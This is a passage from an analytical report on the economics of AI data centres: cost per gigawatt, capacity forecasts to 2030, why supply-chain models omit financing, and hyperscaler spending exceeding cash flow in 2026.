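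Epoch AI made this distinction in November 2025, when it estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. Its more recent figure of $38 billion is also for IT capacity. Asterisk's older *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* simply added about $20 billion for chips to $10 billion for the building.

McKinsey expects companies to invest $5.2 trillion in AI data centres by 2030 and to add 125 GW, or about $42 billion per gigawatt. The total includes some power stations and transmission lines, which most of the other estimates leave out.

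| Estimate | Total per GW | Chips and other computing equipment | Power and cooling | Building and land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterisk | $30 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion for both | |
| Bernstein, 2025 | $35 billion | $20 billion | $12 billion | $3 billion |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | $44 billion | $30 billion | $14 billion for both | |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | $38 billion | $26 billion | $12 billion for both | |
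| McKinsey, 2025 | $42 billion | $25 billion | $10 billion | $6 billion |

Computing equipment makes up between 57 and 68 per cent of the total in all of them. Alphabet's accounts show a similar split for the third quarter of 2026, when it spent about 65 per cent of its technical investment on servers and networking and the rest on data centres.

Nvidia gives higher figures. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, an article that The Information published as partner content. The company told investors in 2025 that the range was $50 billion to $60 billion. Nvidia has an interest in a high number because it sells the most expensive part of the data centre, but Bernstein's analyst suggested that it was looking ahead to later chips that would cost more per gigawatt. Patel's figure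 of around $50 billion, given earlier, supports that explanation. Reasonable prices per gigawatt of total power are $35 billion for the equipment of 2025 and $50 billion for the Rubin systems that began shipping in 2026.

Huang expects the price to keep rising. In June 2026 he said a gigawatt cost $50 billion to $60 billion and would "soon" cost $80 billion to $100 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's GTC Taipei 2026 keynote* (2026). In *GTC 2026 recap*, Lockwood (2026) guessed from the performance of Rubin chips and Nvidia's habit of pricing by value that they might cost nearly five times as much per watt as the previous generation. Applied to Bernstein's $14 billion, that would mean about $70 billion of chips per gigawatt, which looks too high beside Huang's figures.

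### What the forecasts would cost

The totals below multiply the capacity added under each forecast by a price per gigawatt, and the forecasters did not publish them. The calculation starts from 30 GW at the end of 2025, treats each forecast as a figure for the end of 2030 and excludes the cost of replacing old chips. The forecasts mostly count total power, so $35 billion per gigawatt is the price of building with 2025's equipment. The highest price is the lower end of what Huang expects soon.

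| Forecast | GW added | At $35 billion | At $50 billion | At $80 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 105 | $3.7 trillion | $5.3 trillion | $8.4 trillion |
| McKinsey | 125 | $4.4 trillion | $6.3 trillion | $10.0 trillion |
| AI Futures, updated | 270 | $9.5 trillion | $13.5 trillion | $21.6 trillion |
| Europe 2031 | 343 | $12.0 trillion | $17.2 trillion | $27.4 trillion |
| AI Futures, original | 405 | $14.2 trillion | $20.3 trillion | $32.4 trillion |

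Europe 2031's $17 trillion comes to about $2.8 trillion a year over six years, or $3.4 trillion a year over five if the industry has to reach 373 GW by the end of 2030. The first of those five years is nearly over, and the world has added only about 16 GW in it. Going from 46 GW to 373 GW in the remaining four years would cost $4.1 trillion a year at $50 billion per gigawatt, or $2.9 trillion a year at $35 billion.

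Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on all their capital projects in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Europe 2031's forecast would therefore require four to six times as much every year until 2030. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027, and Bank of America expects hyperscalers to spend up to $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Other companies will add to this. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, up from $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which cites the Financial Times.

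World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so $4.1 trillion would be about 4 per cent of it. By comparison, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4 per cent of American output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI. At $50 billion per gigawatt, Patel's ceiling of 200 GW a year would cost $10 trillion a year, nearly a tenth of world output and about 14 times what the four hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026. Even at $35 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $7 trillion a year.

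Spending in 2026 provides a rough check on the price. At $35 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, 16 GW would cost $560 billion to $800 billion. The four hyperscalers and SpaceX together planned to spend a little over $800 billion, which seems to favour the higher price. But about a third of Amazon's spending in the third quarter was outside its cloud business, and all five companies were also paying for sites that had not opened. On the other hand, others owned some of the year's new capacity, so the five companies' total leaves out part of its cost.

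### Adding a budget to the supply chain

The supply-chain model described at the start takes the smallest of several physical limits. Money can be added to it as one more:

$$A = \min\left(P,\ C,\ M,\ D,\ \frac{B}{c}\right)$$

Here *A* is the capacity in gigawatts the industry adds in a year. *P*, *C*, *M* and *D* are the gigawatts that the year's supply of power, chips, memory and data-centre construction would each allow. *B* is the industry's budget and *c* is the cost per gigawatt. The two cases below use invented figures and a cost of $50 billion per gigawatt.

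| | Chips bind | Money binds |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 40 GW | 150 GW |
| Chips | 25 GW | 100 GW |
| Memory | 28 GW | 110 GW |
| Construction | 35 GW | 130 GW |
| Budget | $1.5 trillion, enough for 30 GW | $3 trillion, enough for 60 GW |
| Capacity added | 25 GW | 60 GW |

In the first case, the industry would spend $1.25 trillion and have $250 billion left over. Microsoft had a small version of this problem in October 2026, when it lowered its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. In the second case, every additional $50 billion would add a gigawatt until the budget reached $5 trillion, when chips would become the limit.

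Which case applies in a given year depends on whether budgets grow as fast as the factories and power plants. Suppose yearly additions start at 16 GW and could grow 1.8-fold a year, the rate used earlier. Suppose also that the industry's budget starts at $800 billion and grows by 40 per cent a year, close to the increase Fitzgerald expects from the four hyperscalers in 2027.

| Year | Physically possible | Cost at $50 billion | Budget | Affordable |
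|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 29 GW | $1.4 trillion | $1.1 trillion | 22 GW |
| 2028 | 52 GW | $2.6 trillion | $1.6 trillion | 31 GW |
| 2029 | 93 GW | $4.7 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 44 GW |
| 2030 | 168 GW | $8.4 trillion | $3.1 trillion | 61 GW |

On the physical path, capacity reaches about 390 GW at the end of 2030, slightly more than Europe 2031 forecasts. The budget pays for only about 205 GW. Two forecasters who agree on the physical limits could therefore still differ by almost a factor of two if only one of them accounts for the budget.

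The first row overstates the difference, because memory is likely to limit additions in 2027. If shipments of high-bandwidth memory grow by 47 per cent, as the Korean makers plan, and each gigawatt needs as much of it as in 2026, there will be enough for about 24 GW, which is nearly the same amount as the budget would pay for. The later rows depend almost entirely on the assumed 40 per cent growth in the budget. The four hyperscalers spent 84 per cent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and a budget that kept growing at that rate would pay for the whole physical path.

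### Why the price would not stay at $50 billion

In the formula, the cost per gigawatt does not depend on anything else, but in practice a shortage raises it. In the case where chips are the binding constraint, buyers have $1.5 trillion but can get only 25 GW. If they bid against each other until they have spent it all, a gigawatt costs $60 billion. A larger budget would only raise the price further, so a fully spent budget is poor evidence that money is the binding constraint.

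Memory shows how large this effect has been. A gigawatt of Rubin systems has about 350,000 chips, by the earlier estimate, each with about 768 GB of ordinary memory in addition to its high-bandwidth memory. At the average price in the third quarter of 2026, the ordinary memory would cost $4.1 billion, up from about $0.9 billion a year earlier. If the price of high-bandwidth memory doubles in 2027, that would add another $1.2 billion to $2.2 billion. Together, these increases from the memory shortage would account for roughly a tenth of the $50 billion cost of a gigawatt, although large buyers with long-term contracts probably pay less than the average price.

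Much of the increase Huang expects in the price of a gigawatt has a different cause, which is that each new generation of chips does more work for the same power. The increase from $55 billion to $90 billion is 64 per cent. If computation per watt improves by 40 per cent a year, a gigawatt will do 64 per cent more computation after about a year and a half. If the price takes longer than that to rise, buyers will get more computation for each dollar. The $80 billion column in the table of forecasts therefore represents considerably more compute than the $35 billion column.

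McKinsey's scenarios show no sign of shortages raising prices. The slow scenario works out at $47 billion per gigawatt and the fast one at $39 billion, possibly because some costs do not grow with the number of sites. If factories were already at their limits, the fast scenario should cost more per gigawatt.

### The cost of waiting

A data centre earns nothing until it opens, but its owner must pay for capital from the day it is spent. Suppose a $50 billion site has $30 billion of computing equipment and $20 billion of everything else, and capital costs 10 per cent a year. If the owner spends the $20 billion evenly over two years of construction, each dollar is tied up for a year on average before the site opens, which adds about $2 billion in financing costs. A third year of construction would add another $1 billion.

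Waiting is much more expensive once the chips have arrived. If the finished site then stands idle for six months because the grid connection is late, the owner pays $2.5 billion for the capital. The computing equipment also ages. Over a life of six years, which Alphabet generally uses for its servers, $30 billion of equipment loses $2.5 billion of its value in six months. The two together come to a tenth of the cost of the site. Huang said that an AI data centre "must work the first time, and it must work right away", and the transcript site CEOInterviews, in *William Dally on AI infrastructure investment*, gives the next sentence as "The cost of capital is incredible." (It attributes the passage to Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally.)

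Delays have a modest effect across the industry. If every site stood finished but idle for six months, $1 trillion would pay for 19 GW instead of 20, including the cost of capital. Most of the delays at the five large sites described earlier were shorter than six months.

### Replacing old chips

The yearly cost of a data centre depends far more on how long its chips last than on the price of power. Epoch AI has modelled this cost for a gigawatt of IT capacity owned by a hyperscaler, including a return on the capital. It multiplies the cost of servers and networks by 0.24 and the cost of the building, which lasts for decades, by 0.13, which turns $38 billion of capital into about $7.8 billion a year. Electricity, maintenance and other expenses bring the total to $8.5 billion, of which electricity is only about $0.6 billion under the model's assumptions about prices and use. The total would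 be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years and about $7 billion if it lasted seven.

Replacing old chips takes a small part of the budget while the industry is growing quickly, because they were bought in years when it bought far fewer. If chips last four years, as the AI Futures forecast assumed, most of those installed in 2026 will need replacing in 2030. Replacing the computing equipment for 16 GW would cost about $480 billion, or 16 per cent of the $3.1 trillion budget in the earlier example. That would leave enough for 52 GW of new sites instead of 61 GW.

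Replacement takes a larger share of the budget when growth stops. If the budget stayed at $3.1 trillion after 2030, replacement would take 22 per cent of it in 2031 and about two thirds in 2034, when the chips bought in 2030 for both new and old sites wore out. Keeping 373 GW running without adding capacity would require re-equipping 93 GW a year, at an annual cost of $2.8 trillion. If chips lasted six years instead of four, the figures would be 62 GW and $1.9 trillion.

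Replacing old chips adds compute without adding power capacity. If computation per watt rises 40 per cent a year, chips bought in 2030 would do nearly four times as much as the 2026 chips in the same building. Spending $30 billion to re-equip an existing one-gigawatt site would add about 2.8 times its original compute, after subtracting what the old chips provided. Spending $50 billion on a new site of the same size would add about 3.8 times that original compute, which is less per dollar. A company short of money or power would therefore benefit from replacing its old chips early, but a company short of chips would get more compute by keeping the old ones running and putting all its new ones in new buildings.

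This may be why old chips have kept their value during the shortage. In The Information's partner article, an executive at the cloud company CoreWeave says Nvidia's V100 and A100 chips still earn strong returns well beyond their expected life. CoreWeave benefits if lenders believe this, because it borrows against its chips, but the rise in hourly prices in early 2026 also supports the claim.

### GATE, where expected returns set the investment

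All these calculations take the budget as given. In March 2025 Epoch AI published *GATE* (2025), a model that calculates investment based on what AI is expected to earn. GATE stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, where "endogenous" means determined within the model.

GATE models a world economy run by a single planner who maximises the total value of people's consumption, now and in the future. The planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital such as factories, and AI, which includes chips, data centres and research. Spending on AI adds to the stock of compute. Some of that compute goes to larger training runs, which let AI do a larger share of the tasks people are paid to do, and the rest runs AI workers that do those tasks. Output then rises, which leaves more to invest.

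Two of the feedbacks are built in. The model's stock of compute loses about 30 per cent of its value each year through wear and obsolescence. Compute also becomes more expensive when the planner tries to expand it quickly. To add hardware that would cost *i* at normal prices, the planner has to pay

$$I = \frac{Q}{\chi a H}\left[\left(1 + \frac{a\,i\,H}{Q}\right)^{\chi} - 1\right]$$

where *Q* is the existing stock of compute, *H* is the compute that a dollar buys at normal prices, and *a* and *χ* determine how steeply the cost rises. Epoch AI considers values of *χ* above 2. With *a* = 1 and *χ* = 2.5, chosen for illustration, a planner who buys as much compute in a year as already exists pays 1.9 times the normal price, and one who buys twice as much pays 2.9 times. Unlike the minimum formula, this never sets an absolute limit. More money always buys more compute, at a worse and worse price.

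In the default run, the planner immediately puts 20 per cent of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI listed this among the model's unrealistic predictions. The $25 trillion mentioned earlier is about 24 per cent of world output. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) explains that employers worldwide pay about $50 trillion a year for labour. If AI will eventually do most of that work, bringing that forward even a little is worth an enormous investment.

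Potlogea and Ho also tried making the planner more cautious. In one run, the planner undervalues the benefits of research and assigns a 50 per cent chance to AI never doing more than 30 per cent of tasks. Investment in the first year still comes to about 15 per cent of world output, more than Patel's ceiling would cost. Potlogea and Ho say they cannot fully explain why actual investment is so much lower. They take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

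GATE's most important omission for forecasting compute is a financial system. It has no interest rates, no competing companies and no lenders. Its planner can spend a fifth of the world's output on chips, while a real company has to persuade someone to provide the money and then repay it on time, even if automation comes ten years late. The model also doesn't represent power or chip factories separately. Epoch AI warns users not to read the model's results as forecasts and says the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. GATE estimates how much investment would be worthwhile if its assumptions about automation were right, and that amount could be many times what AI companies can raise.

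## Why do supply-chain models leave financing out?

In the earlier example, a budget growing by 40 per cent a year paid for only about half of the AI capacity that factories and power plants could have supported by 2030. None of the supply-chain forecasts includes a budget. Some of the reasons appear in the forecasts themselves, and their methods suggest others.

### How each analysis treats money

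Epoch AI's 2024 report on training runs estimated that the cluster for its 2030 run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but left open whether anyone would pay for it. *AI in 2030*, also from Epoch AI, has a chapter on investment. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the study that PYMNTS reported on, estimated the cost of the largest machine of 2030. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), two editions of a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, present such findings to policymakers.

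| Analysis | Key wording | Role of money |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Investment decisions are "beyond the scope of this report" | Set aside |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | "Investment is a key uncertainty" | A condition, discussed at length |
| Pilz and colleagues | Growth "ultimately depends on AI applications delivering sufficient economic value" | Costed and judged obtainable |
| AI Futures (Dean) | Chips are "bottlenecked by advanced packaging and HBM production" | A result of the forecast |
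| Europe 2031 | Bottlenecks are "mainly around EUV lithography" | Absent from the listed limits |
| *International AI Safety Report* | "depending on investment and policy decisions" | A condition |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Companies "may sharply reduce scaling investments" | A condition, and a gap in the evidence |

Pilz and colleagues come closest to checking whether enough money would be available, as they do for chips and power. The hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputer had grown 1.9-fold a year, reaching $7 billion for xAI's Colossus in March 2025. If that growth continued, the hardware would cost $200 billion in June 2030, and they added about $90 billion for a building with 9 GW of power. They judged the hardware cost compatible with plans companies had already announced: $80 billion of AI infrastructure from Microsoft in 2025, over $100 billion from Amazon's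 cloud business, and up to $500 billion over four years for OpenAI's Stargate project.

That comparison was generous, because the $290 billion would buy one machine, while the plans covered everything Microsoft and Amazon were building in a year and all of Stargate's sites. But the judgement looks more reasonable now that budgets have grown so much. $290 billion is about 40 per cent of what the four largest hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026.

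The AI Futures forecast calculates spending last. Dean expected chipmakers to produce 60 million H100-equivalents in 2027, with computing hardware costing $15,000 per H100-equivalent. That makes $900 billion, or about $1 trillion with the data centres. The model would not have reduced the number of chips even if the total had come to $5 trillion.

Money does affect how Dean divides the chips among companies. He expected Meta's share of the world's compute to fall from 12 to 9 per cent because its AI revenue would not justify building as fast as its rivals. He also thought Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI partly because its lower revenue gave it less access to capital. A company that runs out of money therefore loses chips to a richer one, and the world total stays the same, but only while enough rich buyers remain.

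### Feasible or likely?

Epoch AI said in 2024 that it left investment out because it was asking what would be technically possible. This is a good reason when estimating an upper bound, because it does not matter whether anybody would pay for a training run if the chips and power for it cannot exist by 2030.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, accepts that scaling is feasible but notes that this is no evidence that developers would be "prepared to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required". It then cites a 2024 conclusion that such spending was plausible, which was also Epoch AI's view. Epoch AI had suggested developments that might persuade investors, such as a model like GPT-5 earning more than $20 billion in its first year, or AI that could work independently in the background, but it included neither in its calculation of the largest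 possible training run.

This reason does not apply to the AI Futures and Europe 2031 forecasts, which estimate how much compute the world will have. Such forecasts need to account for anything that could stop construction. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the physical inputs will be sufficient and, if they are, a 60 per cent chance that companies can raise the money. The chance that the industry builds the capacity is then 48 per cent, and a forecast based only on physical inputs would overstate it as 80 per cent.

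Readers can easily mistake one for the other, and the conditions tend to get lost as findings pass between documents. In 2024 Epoch AI wrote that its analysis covered "the expansion of production capabilities, investment, and technological advancements". The examples that follow are packaging plants, power stations and the spread of data centres, so "investment" seems to mean what suppliers already planned to build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes analyses of "constraints such as production capabilities, investment, and technological progress". A reader would naturally conclude that someone had tested whether the money would be available.

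The same report is more careful elsewhere. It warns that the fivefold yearly growth in training compute would slow substantially if AI investments fail to produce revenue. It also says there is little evidence that capital spending, energy supply and chip manufacturing can keep pace. But the chapter's opening summary gives a 125-fold increase in training compute by 2030 "without hitting hard limits in energy, chips, or data", a list that omits money.

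Similarly, PYMNTS opened its report on the study by Pilz and colleagues by saying that companies were "likely to be able to get the chips and capital they need". It waited until later in the article to quote the condition that trends continue, and it left out the researchers' warning that everything depended on AI earning enough. Pilz and colleagues encouraged this reading by writing in their summary that the requirements for chips and money "can likely be met".

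### Capital is hard to count

None of the forecasters says they omitted capital because it is hard to count, but their methods suggest that this difficulty matters. Pilz and colleagues had a range for chip production, so they could estimate that the leading machine of 2030 would need between 1 and 27 per cent of that year's AI chips. They had no such total for capital, so they compared the machine's cost with a few announcements.

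Factories are easier to forecast than budgets, partly because they take so long to build. An analyst in 2026 can already see most of the chip plants that will be working in 2028, but a company can change its budget within a quarter. Chiam and colleagues found that analysts' expectations of Google's capital spending for 2026 had roughly doubled, and a budget can fall just as quickly.

This uncertainty justifies a wide range for the budget, but it is a weak reason for leaving the budget out of a model. Epoch AI's 2024 model handled the very uncertain supply of training data by drawing random values from a wide range, and could have treated a budget the same way.

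### Forecasting revenue means forecasting AI

A budget for 2030 depends on what investors expect AI to earn, which depends on what AI will be able to do. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* acknowledges this difficulty and argues that investment allows compute to grow, more compute makes AI more capable, and better AI gives investors a reason to keep investing. Each step is plausible, but together they form a loop that could also run in reverse. If investment fell, AI would improve more slowly, and investors would have less reason to return.

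The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes OECD scenarios in which financing could limit AI progress. In one, progress stalls by 2030, and a large drop in investment is among the possible causes. In another, progress slows partly because investors see lower returns.

Epoch AI tried to support its argument with independent evidence. The revenue of the leading AI companies had been growing about threefold a year, which would bring it to hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Nvidia's share price in 2025 made sense only if its yearly revenue rose to about $200 billion, and companies' spending plans matched the trend until 2028. Revenue is the best evidence of the three because customers have paid it. Share prices and spending plans show that investors were optimistic, which helps to predict what they will fund in the next two or three years but is much less useful for predicting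 what they will fund in 2030.

Dean kept his forecast of chip production almost entirely separate from his forecast of AI. His financial figures depend much more than his chip forecast on the AI 2027 scenario's very rapid progress, and they project that the leading company's revenue will grow from $14 billion in 2025 to $140 billion in 2027. If he had limited chip production by revenue, anyone who doubted the scenario would also have had to doubt the number of chips. He avoided this by assuming, in effect, that buyers would pay for whatever the factories could make.

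By his own figures, that assumes a lot. The leading company would spend $100 billion on compute in 2027, which its revenue of $140 billion could cover. But the whole industry would spend $1 trillion on data centres that year, so most of the money would have to come from other companies' businesses or from investors and lenders.

### The wage bill

If AI might one day do most paid work, almost any investment in it can look worthwhile. Epoch AI made this argument in a 2024 analysis that left out investment decisions. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could replace them would justify spending trillions of dollars to capture even part of that sum, before counting any gains from faster economic growth. GATE, described earlier, models the same idea.

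The costs are small compared with the world's wages. Europe 2031's 373 GW of total power would include roughly 270 to 310 GW of IT capacity. At the $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt given earlier, owning and running all of that capacity would cost between $2.3 trillion and $2.6 trillion a year at 2026 prices, or about 4 per cent of the world's wages.

However, AI companies would have to collect that amount as revenue, and they would receive only part of the value of their systems' work. If they could charge a fifth of the wages they replaced, AI would have to do about a fifth of all paid work, by value, to cover the cost, or about two fifths if they could charge only a tenth. Some revenue would come from work that nobody is paid to do today, which would lower these shares.

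Competition could keep prices down even if AI became very useful. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans thinks every current trend points towards AI models becoming a low-margin commodity. Customers would then keep most of the gains, and the investment could be worthwhile for the world even if the companies that made it lost money.

A very large possible payoff also matters less to a lender than to a shareholder. Suppose a bank lends for a year at 8 per cent and has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. On average it will get back 0.9 × 1.08, or about 97 cents for each dollar lent, however rich the borrower becomes if the project succeeds. The wage bill can explain why shareholders would take large risks on AI, but lenders need good security or a high chance of repayment.

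### More money than chips

In 2026 forecasters had a more practical reason to leave money out, since the largest buyers could not spend as much as they wanted. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that "hyperscalers would deploy even more capital if they could", but that advanced logic and memory were in short supply. They had asked every smaller cloud company they knew for a small cluster and found that customers had already reserved everything. Prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. The IEA found that bottlenecks were making the most aggressive near-term forecasts less likely "despite booming investment".

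Demand for the chips' output also seemed to be growing faster than supply. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, estimated how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate. Epoch AI published it in a series for its authors' more informal views, which the institute does not necessarily share. The estimate assumed that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40 per cent of the world's AI compute, were running the open model Kimi K2.6.

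A rack of 72 chips has to do arithmetic and to move data in and out of memory, and it can do both at once. The time for a batch is therefore set by whichever takes longer. For *B* users who each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, the calculation for a GB200 rack gives

$$t \approx \max(1.5B,\ 869 + 0.5B)\ \text{milliseconds}$$

Below about 870 users, moving data takes longer than the arithmetic, so adding users makes better use of the rack. Above that number, arithmetic is the limit, and adding users only makes each one wait longer. Emberson and Sevilla then allowed for a technique in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check. Finally, they compared their results with 111 benchmark runs, in which the chips reached about 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed.

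The result was 20 billion output tokens a second for prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion for 25,000 and 500 million for 128,000. They expected this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. Demand was growing about tenfold a year by two rough measures. One was the number of tokens that Google processed. The other was an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens in a quarter, or about 5 billion a second.

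The growth rates are better evidence than the suggestion that a shortage was near. If those 5 billion tokens include prompts, and eight in nine of them are input, the providers wrote about 570 million tokens a second. That is a thirty-fifth of what the chips could produce with short prompts. With demand growing tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, the gap would take more than three years to close:

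$$\frac{\ln 35}{\ln(10/3.4)} \approx 3.3\ \text{years}$$

Judging by its price, GPT-5.5 may cost four times as much to run as Kimi. If the average model did too, the gap would close in about two years. Counting the other 60 per cent of the world's compute would delay that date, while allowing for the compute used for training would bring it forward.

Capacity could fall short of demand when prompts are long. Emberson and Sevilla estimated that if all the software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as those at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With the longest prompts, the chips could produce 500 million. The November finding that capacity for agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year suggests that supply is growing somewhat faster than they assumed, but still less than tenfold.

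AI companies rationed their services in 2026. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, Anthropic made subscribers' allowances run out faster at peak hours and stopped some outside tools from using flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as the number of developers using its coding assistant each week reached four million.

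This is strong evidence that customers wanted more AI than the companies could provide at existing prices, but it doesn't show what they would pay for it. Google's count includes summaries that it gives away with search results, and a subscriber on a flat rate pays nothing extra for another thousand tokens. Revenue is better evidence. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $6 billion in February 2026 alone, and Chiam and colleagues thought it would have risen more with more compute.

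Evans thinks the shortage is temporary. He argues that the crunch in the first half of 2026 came mainly from one use, software development, and that at least a trillion dollars' worth of new data centres is on the way. If other uses do not grow in the same way, the industry could have plenty of chips in a few years but too little revenue to pay for more.

The hyperscalers are also the buyers least likely to run short of money. OpenAI's trouble signing computing deals showed that one buyer can lack money while another lacks chips. There was enough capital for the chips available in 2026, but there may not be enough for those of 2030. Epoch AI noted in May that AI capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that speeding up the growth of compute would therefore require "dramatic economic changes".

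### Money inside the physical figures

A forecast that leaves out financing can still depend on it through its growth rates. The computing power of the chips sold each year has grown about 2.5-fold. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much compute each year. Spending must therefore have grown by about

$$\frac{2.5}{1.35} \approx 1.85$$

times a year. Pilz and colleagues found nearly the same relation in single machines, whose performance grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. They attributed the growth in performance mainly to a surge in investment.

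Extending the growth in chips to 2030 therefore also extends the growth in spending. At 1.85-fold a year, spending would rise nearly twelvefold in four years, from about $800 billion in 2026 to over $9 trillion in 2030. The earlier calculation, which started from gigawatts, gave a similar figure of $8.4 trillion.

Past growth rates also reflect every limit at once, so it is hard to tell what caused a change in them. Europe 2031 treats the coming shortage of EUV machines as continuing a slowdown that has already begun. But most EUV capacity still goes to non-AI chips, so something else must have caused the slowdown so far. Packaging and memory are likely causes, and tighter budgets may have contributed.

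Estimates of factory capacity also involve financial decisions. Before allowing for harder manufacturing, Dean forecast that packaging and memory capacity would double each year, while TSMC and SK Hynix were planning for annual growth of about 1.6-fold. Over three years, doubling gives nearly twice as much capacity as the suppliers' planned rate. Dean was, in effect, predicting that they would invest more than they planned. This was a good prediction for packaging, since TSMC did expand faster.

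Epoch AI warned in its 2024 conclusion that chip production might be limited if capital spending did not accelerate substantially. For example, the 3 nm shortage of 2026 arose largely because TSMC had been slow to raise its spending, although by then nobody could have bought the missing wafers at any price.

If lenders and investors doubted that the AI labs could honour their long-term commitments, TSMC would again have reason to build less. Forecasters would then see fewer wafers in 2030 and might again attribute the shortage to physical limits.

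### Consultancies start from the money

Consultancies and market-research firms consider money but leave out supply-chain limits. McKinsey priced its build-out without checking the gigawatts against the output of chip factories. Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) describes a forecast that is built from 14 large companies and 38 smaller cloud and government-backed operators and tracks who funds, builds and uses the capacity. This can show which buyers might run out of money. But if every company plans to buy more chips than it can get, the sum of their plans will be too high.

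*The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026) presents a report by energy researchers at Enverus that takes the supply-chain approach, treating the growth of AI compute as a question of how much factories can produce. The researchers recommend checking five indicators every quarter, ranging from orders for EUV machines to how fully packaging lines are used. The EUV orders could also help an analyst who starts with financing, because a chipmaker that orders a machine today is committing its own capital and will recover it only if AI companies can still pay for chips several years from now.

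## Can the money be raised?

A company can pay for data centres with the cash its business brings in, borrow the money, sell new shares, or get a supplier to share the risk. Until recently the hyperscalers relied mostly on their own cash, but in 2026 that was no longer enough.

### Spending passes cash flow

In June 2026 Epoch AI (2026) fitted exponential trends to the quarterly operating cash flow and capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure had grown by about 70 per cent a year and operating cash flow by about 23 per cent. If these trends continued, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend at a different date made this happen about a quarter earlier or later.

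As predicted, the five companies spent more in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. They spent $230 billion and brought in $199 billion, according to figures from Binance Research in CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026). Over the first nine months of the year, they brought in $542.9 billion and spent $556.9 billion, according to a Reuters analysis reported in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). If the two counts use the same definitions, the companies had a surplus of about $17 billion in the first half. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that spending first exceeded the money coming in during the second quarter, which is possible if the first quarter's surplus was larger than the second quarter's deficit.

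Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were less accurate.

| Company | Crossing expected in June 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already crossed | Spending above cash flow |
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | Spending above cash flow |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | Spending above cash flow by $9.07 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Spending above cash flow |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Cash flow still above spending |

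Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative two quarters earlier than the trend implied, and Meta's a year earlier, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*. This happened because spending grew faster than the trend, not because their businesses were doing badly. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the same quarter as Alphabet's shortfall, to $30.7 billion, according to UA.News' *Alphabet reports negative free cash flow of $9.07 billion*. Over the first nine months, the five companies' capital expenditure doubled, while their operating cash flow rose 29 per cent.

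The companies found some of the money by cutting share buybacks by 83 per cent, from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion, in the first nine months of the year. They can make this cut only once, and Microsoft accounts for nearly all the remaining buybacks.

The five companies could still pay for a large build-out from their cash flow. Suppose that cash flow is about $750 billion in 2026 and grows 23 per cent a year. They would then have about $5.2 trillion to spend from 2027 to 2030. At $50 billion per gigawatt, going from 46 GW at the end of 2026 to McKinsey's 156 GW would cost $5.5 trillion, which they could nearly cover if they spent their cash on nothing else. Reaching Europe 2031's 373 GW would cost $4.1 trillion a year, as calculated earlier, and others would have to provide about $2.8 trillion of that each year.

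### What the bond market can take

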